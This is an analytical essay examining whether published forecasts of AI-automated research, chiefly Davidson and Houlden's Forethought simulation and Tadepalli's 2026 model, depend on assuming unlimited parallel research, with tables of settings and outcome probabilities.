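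A plateau could have other causes, which the experiment would need to rule out. Each agent would need its own chips, because a shared pool that filled up would produce the same pattern. Researchers would have to try several ways of organising the agents, because ten identical agents might reach a plateau long before ten specialists did. They would also need to check that the plateau moves when they change its supposed cause. If experiments set the limit, running them on faster chips should shorten the five hours, but a better system for sharing results should make little difference.

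Slowly diminishing returns would be harder to interpret, because with few group sizes and noisy results, a logarithmic curve could look like one that reaches a limit. The experiment could still show that extra agents add little within the range tested, which may be enough for a forecast over that range.

### Taking past improvements apart

Trammell's second proposal, in the technical paper behind his report, is to study past improvements. Programmers have competed publicly to train NanoGPT to a fixed standard in the shortest time, and their record-breaking programs form a long series of small changes. Researchers could test whether those changes depended on one another.

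If two changes each cut training time by 20 percent when added alone to the original program, and by 36 percent when added together, their effects are independent and two teams could have found them at the same time. If the second change does nothing alone but saves 20 percent once the first is in place, people probably had to find them in order. Repeating this test for the whole series of improvements would give an estimate of its serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain in which each improvement depends on the one before. With a hundred improvements and a serial depth of five, a large enough group might have made them all in five rounds, but with a depth of 80, extra researchers could have saved little time.

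The historical order alone doesn't show whether an idea depended on earlier ones, because people normally build on the latest record whether or not their idea needs it. The same is true of AI agents. Within the first 200 trials, Ning and colleagues could trace the starting points of 12 successful trials by specialist agents, and 10 of these built on a different specialist's trial. The agents therefore used one another's work, but some of their ideas might have worked just as well on the original program.

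The test could also overstate how well research runs in parallel, because two changes may have independent effects even though nobody would have thought of the second without seeing the first succeed. It could also understate it, since people who work in sequence tend to find improvements that suit the current program. A large group starting at the same time might have found improvements that depended less on order.

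*An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that such experiments may not settle the wider debate soon, because near-term ones would use agents that probably cannot carry out the whole research process. Returns to these agents' research would diminish even if later systems, able to do all of it, could set off an explosion. This is a serious problem for measuring r with today's agents. It matters less for λ, because comparing ten agents with a thousand of the same kind can reveal a limit on parallel work even if neither group could run a laboratory alone. But a limit measured on current systems could be lower than the limit at full automation, because more capable agents might raise it.

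## How much published forecasts depend on unlimited parallel research

Nobody has yet measured the ceiling on parallel research, and most forecasters have left it out. How much this omission matters varies between forecasts, and sometimes between numbers in the same forecast.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's August 2025 forecast for Forethought is a good test case because they published its equations, its settings and the reasons for them. The forecast uses the Jones equation and does not limit how fast software can improve at a given moment.

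### The simulation and its settings

Davidson and Houlden start their forecast on the day of full automation, with the standard scenario of 30 copies per researcher, each running at 30 times human speed. They hold the number of chips constant and let research labour grow in proportion to software. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality.

The simulation advances one software doubling at a time, using this rule:

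next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r_cog − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when research labour doubles. At the median, λ is 0.6 and labour has a weight of one half, so p is 0.3. The returns to labour with the stock of chips fixed, r_cog, equal p/β. Progress accelerates whenever r_cog is above 1, and with β at 0.25 it is 1.2.

The simulation draws random values for four settings, many times over, and counts how often each outcome occurs:

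| Setting | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to labour, r_cog | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Response to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the best possible software, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

More than three years of AI progress fit into one year in about 60 percent of draws, and into four months in about 40 percent. More than ten years of progress fit into one year in about 20 percent of draws, and into four months in about 10 percent.

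A "year of AI progress" means the progress made in one year at the 2020 to 2024 pace, from better software and more computing power combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software. If computing power stays fixed, all progress must come from software, so three years of AI progress require six years' worth of software progress.

The last setting in the table is a limit on how good software can become. To estimate it, Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. They then list ways to learn more efficiently than a person does, such as studying only relevant material or having better teachers. Adding these up, they estimate that the best possible software would be between a million and 10^16 times as efficient as the software at that time.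 They call this setting a massive uncertainty.

As software approaches the limit, r_cog falls by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero. A run that starts at the median of 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. If r_cog stayed at 1.2, software in the median run would reach infinity after about 11 months. With the decline, progress speeds up until it is a third faster than on the first day, then slows.

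Software can still improve implausibly fast before it reaches the limit on quality. With the first three settings at their highest values and the limit at its median distance, the first doubling takes just under three days, the 25th takes about five minutes, and at its fastest software doubles in less than a second. Few draws come close to those settings. But even with r_cog at 1.9, the middle of the range in which progress accelerates, and everything else at the median, software at its fastest doubles about once a day, which is less time than many experiments take.

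Ord makes the related complaint that models of self-improving AI neglect the generation time, which is the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden's variant with retraining includes a penalty for shortening this time but sets no minimum.

### Where the starting speed comes from

The median initial speed-up of eight rests on several kinds of evidence, and only part of it assumes unlimited parallel work.

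| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked for a total | 10 |
| The same researchers, asked about each source of gain separately | 28 |
| Researchers asked how much a shortage of chips would slow them down | 21 |
| Adding up specific gains, for an AI that matches the best human programmers | 5 |
| Adding up specific gains, for an AI that exceeds the best human researchers | 417 |
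| The Jones equation with compute included | 15 |

The third, fourth and fifth rows draw on the research behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. Davidson and Houlden think their automated researcher is closer to the expert programmer in the fourth row than to the superhuman researcher in the fifth.

The interview figures don't depend on a power law. The people who gave them could allow for slow experiments and badly divided work, and most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The lack of a ceiling on parallel research directly affects only the last row of the table.

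That last figure is the product of 2.8 for the extra copies (30^0.3) and 5.5 for the extra speed (30^0.5). If a company could use only ten of every 30 copies, the speed-up would be 11 instead of 15. If the extra copies added nothing, it would be 5.5, so any limit on the number of copies cuts this estimate by less than a factor of three.

Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a median speed-up of eight, which is below most of their estimates. The formula gives the same speed-up for a company that can use only three or four of every 30 copies. Their low median therefore has some of the same effect on the first day as a ceiling on parallel research, although they had other reasons for choosing it. One was that weaker AI systems will have found the easiest improvements before full automation.

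Part of the eightfold speed-up, which the forecasts measure against the pace of 2020 to 2024, may come before full automation and leave a smaller jump when full automation arrives. This seems to have begun, since METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before.

### How much the starting speed explains

If each run kept its starting speed for the whole period, so that only the initial jump mattered, three years of AI progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least six. The threshold is six rather than three because software would also have to supply the half of progress that used to come from compute. About 60 percent of the speed-ups in the range are that large.

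| Outcome | Published forecast | If the starting speed never changed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The forecast's best-known number can therefore be reached without acceleration. It is slightly lower than the constant-speed figure, because progress slows from the start in roughly 40 percent of draws. The constant-speed figure of 17 percent for ten years of progress in one year ignores the limit on software quality. That limit is less than ten years of progress away in 40 percent of draws, so including it would lower the figure to about 10 percent. The figures for four months depend much more on acceleration. At constant speed, the 41 percent falls by half. The 12 percent for ten years of progress in four months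 falls to zero, because that pace would require a speed-up of 60 and the range stops at 32.

Removing the gain from extra copies would divide every initial speed-up in the range by 2.8, and the 60 percent in the first row would fall to 24 percent. This overstates the effect of a ceiling, because the interview figures never included a separate factor of 2.8 for copies, and some extra copies would still be useful even under a fairly low ceiling.

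Even a constant pace depends on extra labour, which has to make up for the problems getting harder. How much labour the simulation needs is clearest in a single run with every setting at its median:

| How much of the later growth in AI labour is useful | Starting speed-up | Software doublings in the first year | Equivalent AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 8 | 35 | 4.4 years |
| Useful labour doubles once for every two doublings of software | 8 | 16 | 2 years |
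| None of it | 8 | 11 | 1.4 years |
| None of it, and the 30 copies add nothing on the first day | 2.9 | 7 | 0.8 years |

At the old pace, software would have doubled four times in that year and supplied half a year of AI progress. All four rows are well above that, but only the first exceeds three years. So the headline result depends on labour continuing to help as it multiplies. If useful labour grew only half as fast as software in percentage terms, the median run would produce less than half the progress it does in the simulation.

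### Acceleration at the median and at the extreme

In the simulation, the pace of progress doubles p(1 − 1/r_cog) times for each doubling of software. At the median this is 0.05, so the pace would take 20 software doublings to double, but r_cog falls below 1 first. At the aggressive end, where r_cog is 3.6 and p is 0.6, the pace doubles about every 2.3 software doublings.

Davidson and Houlden describe a typical explosion as one in which the pace of progress doubles with every five doublings of software. They base this on an r_cog of 2.5, which they say is close to the median of the cases in which progress accelerates. But in their own distribution that median is about 1.9, which means the pace doubles about every seven software doublings. The typical explosion therefore accelerates somewhat more slowly than they describe.

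The extremely fast outcomes come mostly from draws with a high p and a high r_cog, which also depend most on unlimited parallel work. When p is high, adding labour to an already enormous workforce still speeds up progress substantially. If p instead fell as the workforce grew, these runs would lose most of their acceleration. Davidson and Houlden keep p constant within each run, so their random draws cover different strengths of diminishing returns but never a limit on parallel work.

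They also sample p and r_cog independently. They argue that past growth rates are evidence about r_cog and little else, so someone who learns that p is high should conclude that β is high too. That is reasonable for estimates drawn from steady growth, but it doesn't help with a sudden rise in labour, where p matters on its own.

### What three years of progress means in copies

The simulation measures software in copy-equivalents. Software doubles when an improvement is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers working in parallel, whether the improvement lets a company run more copies or makes each copy faster or smarter.

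Davidson and Houlden estimate that software, measured this way, doubled every three months in recent years. They start with training efficiency, which doubles every eight or nine months, and shorten that to six to allow for improvements made after initial training. They then halve the six months because a more efficiently trained model is also more capable, and they consider the extra capability worth more than the extra copies.

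Six years' worth of software progress therefore contains 24 doublings, which multiply copy-equivalents by 17 million. Ten years of AI progress require 80 doublings, or a factor of about 10^24. These gains come on top of the 900-fold increase on the first day.

| AI progress from software alone | Software doublings | Increase in copy-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 256-fold |
| 3 years | 24 | 17 million-fold |
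| 10 years | 80 | 10^24-fold |

Taken literally, the forecast of a 20 percent chance of ten years' progress in one year implies a 20 percent chance that an AI company gains the equivalent of a trillion trillion times its AI workforce, and that even the last workers added still speed up progress. No company could run or organise that many workers. Any remotely plausible limit on parallel research would rule the forecast out.

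But Davidson and Houlden don't expect nearly that many actual copies. They cite Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute, equal to about six years of AI progress, might bring a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Six years of progress correspond to 48 software doublings. The thousandfold increase in copies accounts for ten of these and the extra speed for about three, so the other 35 have to come from greater intelligence.

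If the same proportions hold for three years of progress, the number of copies rises about 32-fold instead of 17 million-fold. With p at 0.3, those extra copies make progress 2.8 times as fast, about the same gain as from the 30 copies on the first day. Together the two gains multiply to about eight, so a ceiling that applied only to the number of researchers could slow progress by at most that factor by then, even if it made every extra copy useless. The rest of the forecast depends on whether greater intelligence keeps speeding up progress.

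### Two errors that might cancel

Davidson accepts that adding literal copies could not keep helping at the same rate forever. He argues that the simulation makes two unrealistic assumptions that may roughly cancel out. It treats greater intelligence as extra copies, although no number of average researchers could match a genius, and it lets extra copies help without limit, although real copies would not. The forecast could still be about right if most of the "copies" stand for intelligence and further intelligence keeps helping.

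He illustrates the conversion with an example. Suppose a team whose members are one standard deviation more productive progresses 1.5 times as fast, and tripling the number of researchers would have the same effect. The simulation then treats each further standard deviation as another tripling. A researcher nearly six standard deviations above average is ten times as effective and counts as about 500 average researchers. The conversion remains valid as long as the tenfold figure is right, even if 500 average researchers could never do what that person does.

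The defence works for the later part of the forecast but not for the initial jump. In the standard scenario, 30 AI systems replace each researcher, and each system is by definition only as capable as that researcher. They add only numbers and speed, so no extra intelligence offsets a limit on how many can work together. In the earlier calculation, the possible error in the initial jump was a factor of 2.8 or less.

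The later part of the progress requires intelligence to keep helping far beyond the small range covered by studies of human productivity. About 17 of the 24 doublings in three years of progress would come from greater intelligence. At one tripling per standard deviation, those 17 doublings require researchers around ten standard deviations above a typical researcher at an AI company. The defence replaces an extrapolation about very large teams with one about very intelligent researchers. The second extrapolation is more believable, since a smarter researcher can skip steps that a larger team would have to carry out, but even that researcher has to wait for the experiments that remain.

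The result depends heavily on the value of intelligence, which Davidson estimates in two ways. His median settings imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes AI researchers progress four times as fast. His other estimate, based on a survey of AI company staff and Greenblatt's work on how much compute separates weaker experts from stronger ones, is 2.2 times. This second figure could be too low, because some of the compute in Greenblatt's estimate goes into faster thinking and more copies.

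The gap between 4 and 2.2 compounds. After three tenfold increases, researchers are 64 times as effective with the higher figure and 11 times as effective with the lower one. The choice of figure also changes the returns to research. The simulation counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of copy-equivalents, but with the lower figure it would count as only about 1.1. If nothing else changed, r_cog would fall from 1.2 to about 0.7, and progress in the median run would slow down from the first day.

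The steps behind Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2 support the same conclusion. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and double it because better training also makes models more capable. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements after initial training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments will stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns worsen as software improves.

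In an appendix, they ignore capability gains and count only improvements that let a company run more copies. This gives an r_cog between 1 and 2, and they conclude that the returns are fairly likely to exceed 1 even without gains in intelligence. However, the appendix omits the three downward corrections, which together reduced the main estimate by 70 percent. Applying them would lower the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. At those values, a growing population of equally intelligent AI researchers would not set off an explosion even if they could all work in parallel. The forecast therefore depends less on the limit on parallel research than it first appears, and more on the value of intelligence.

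### Judgement and variety

Trammell agrees that AI researchers could improve in ways unrelated to their number. They might develop better "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, much faster than people can. That would partly avoid the ceiling, because a team that chooses its experiments well needs fewer rounds of them. Trammell still describes growth in researcher numbers as the main channel in most models of self-improving AI. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, numbers are only nominally the main channel, because its unit doesn't show how much of the gain comes from intelligence.

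A lack of cognitive variety currently makes the error worse, because copies of one AI model share the same blind spots. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. The standard scenario counts 30 copies of one system as equal to 30 different people of the same ability, but the copies are worth less if they keep making the same mistakes. Trammell expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, which would reverse the effect, but doing so would take its own research.

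Davidson and Houlden's simulation also omits the benefit of having researchers who never leave to found rival companies. Trammell notes that this benefit is very large in some growth models. It would not require more researchers to work in parallel, but it is hard to say how much it would matter to a company that had already replaced its whole research staff.

### Whether capability can replace numbers

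In the cancelling argument, intelligence and numbers are interchangeable. Tadepalli separates them in his October 2026 model, defining capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

An AI that can write code becomes more capable if it also learns to design experiments. With a fixed number of chips, however, the company has to spread them over more tasks, so it gains no additional AI labour. If the AI learns to write the same code with half the computation, it becomes more efficient, and the company can run twice as much AI on the same chips. But if it never learns to design experiments, people still have to do that work, which holds back everything else. Progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

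Tadepalli gives each a measure of returns, which has to exceed 1. He gets 1.07 for efficiency by dividing its growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff at AI companies, 0.86 a year.

For capability, he has to estimate how quickly the set of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. He uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50 percent success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human work. His estimate of the returns to capability is 3.45.

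When he varies his assumptions, both measures exceed 1 in 49 percent of draws, and efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the ranges he uses for his assumptions only span the published evidence.

This result challenges Davidson's defence. If efficiency limits progress, an AI that can take on new kinds of work adds nothing to the supply of research labour. Rapid gains in capability then can't compensate, so converting them into copy-equivalents would overstate the acceleration. The challenge is only partial because Tadepalli counts doing the same task better as efficiency. In his model, an AI that designs excellent experiments is equivalent to one that designs adequate experiments very efficiently. He acknowledges that quality and quantity remain interchangeable within a task, but considers this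 easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole.

His model also keeps the Jones equation's power law, so it sets no limit on parallel research, and his central result is unusually sensitive to such a limit. If every 10 percent increase in AI labour brought only a 9 percent increase in the labour a company can use, the returns to efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.96, and the central estimate would switch from acceleration to slowdown. The share of draws that pass the efficiency test would drop from 56 percent to roughly 47 percent. If usable labour grew only half as fast as AI labour, about 8 percent would pass.

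Tadepalli's equations leave out one way the surplus of capability might help. AI systems capable of managing large research projects could raise the number of agents that can usefully work together. If so, capability would affect the supply of useful labour, and the strong growth in capability that Tadepalli finds would be a reason to expect the limit on that number to rise.

### When the simulation could understate progress

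Davidson and Houlden made several choices that could offset or outweigh the lack of a ceiling. The clearest is their assumption that AI companies get no more chips. Forethought has also considered what would happen if AI improved chip design and the factories that make chips. Its *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent, compared with 65 percent for chip technology alone and 80 percent for chip production alone. More chips would allow more experiments at once, and faster chips would raise the ceiling directly by shortening the experiments that have to happen in order. But these improvements depend on work in laboratories and factories, so they would affect a four-month forecast less than one covering several years.

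Intelligence beyond the human range could add more to research than comparisons among people suggest. An AI more capable than any previous researcher may easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone before it. People within the normal range of ability compete for the same easy discoveries, so measurements among them would miss this advantage. Davidson thinks accounting for it would tend to raise his estimate. If smarter researchers do find a fresh supply of easy problems, β would also be lower than past data indicate.

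The simulation leaves out radical changes in how AI works, such as a new method of learning that makes current measures of efficiency irrelevant. Davidson and Houlden say this omission leads them to underestimate both extremes, since the present approach could also stop producing gains shortly after full automation.

They also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of at least ten years of progress within one year rises from 17 to 32 percent, and the chance of that much progress within four months rises from 12 to 24 percent. They attribute this mainly to more optimistic settings, because this version starts earlier, when software has more room to improve and the returns to research are higher. The gradual speedup would give companies time to improve the tools that coordinate AI researchers, so a limit on parallel work would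 probably be less severe. But this version doesn't include such a limit either, and it needs more copy-equivalents the longer the acceleration lasts.

The simulation would understate progress overall only if these omissions mattered more than the missing ceiling. That is most plausible for the result of three years of progress in one year, because the initial jump accounts for most of the progress, the median speed-up is cautious, and the company needs only about 32 times as many actual copies. It is much less plausible for ten years of progress in four months. Higher intelligence could replace a great many copies, but software would have to double 80 times in four months, or once every day and a half on average, and some of the discoveries would have to build on others.

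Other forecasters have used different methods and reached both faster and slower results. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their simulation gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*. That forecast relies less on the returns to research and more on how long people would take to build superhuman AI without help. A forecast that divides a human timeline by a large speed-up, instead of using the Jones equation, is open to the same doubt about steps that can't be shortened.

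### The 2026 innovation-network model

Davidson and Houlden returned to the question in 2026 in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, written with the economists Anton Korinek and Basil Halperin. The paper models a network of research sectors in which progress in one can speed up progress in another. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips would let software researchers run more experiments. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these links, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

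In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Such limited automation is enough because the sectors strengthen one another.

A fixed ceiling on the pace of progress would limit technology to exponential growth, so this simulation, which produces a singularity, cannot have one. A singularity is still possible if the ceiling rises as technology improves, as in Trammell's intermediate case, but the paper's condition for explosive growth includes no such ceiling. It depends only on whether the feedback loops are strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Trammell wrote in July 2026 that the models economists and AI forecasters had used did not include parallelization technology at all.

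The paper considers bottlenecks from tasks that still need people, and finds that they don't overturn the result if automation of tasks advances fast enough. Automating these tasks removes the shortage of human labour but doesn't shorten the wait between dependent experiments. For example, a company that automates every task in a week-long testing cycle still needs a week for the test.

Leaving out a limit on useful parallel research may affect a model of several sectors less than a model of software alone. If software researchers ran out of useful parallel work, a company or an economy could move computing power to chip design or robotics until better tools created more of that work. Different sectors can also advance at the same time without duplicating one another's discoveries. But physical research involves longer waits than software research, because factories take time to build and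 materials take time to test.

The size of the error in the six-year figure would depend on when the economy reached the ceiling. In the basic Jones equation, growth is ten times its starting rate when 90% of the time to the singularity has passed. If the same pattern held here, a ceiling at ten times the starting rate would leave the first five years and five months unchanged and replace the last seven months with steady, very fast growth. A ceiling that slowed software research from the first day would delay everything that followed, including gains in other sectors that depend on better software.
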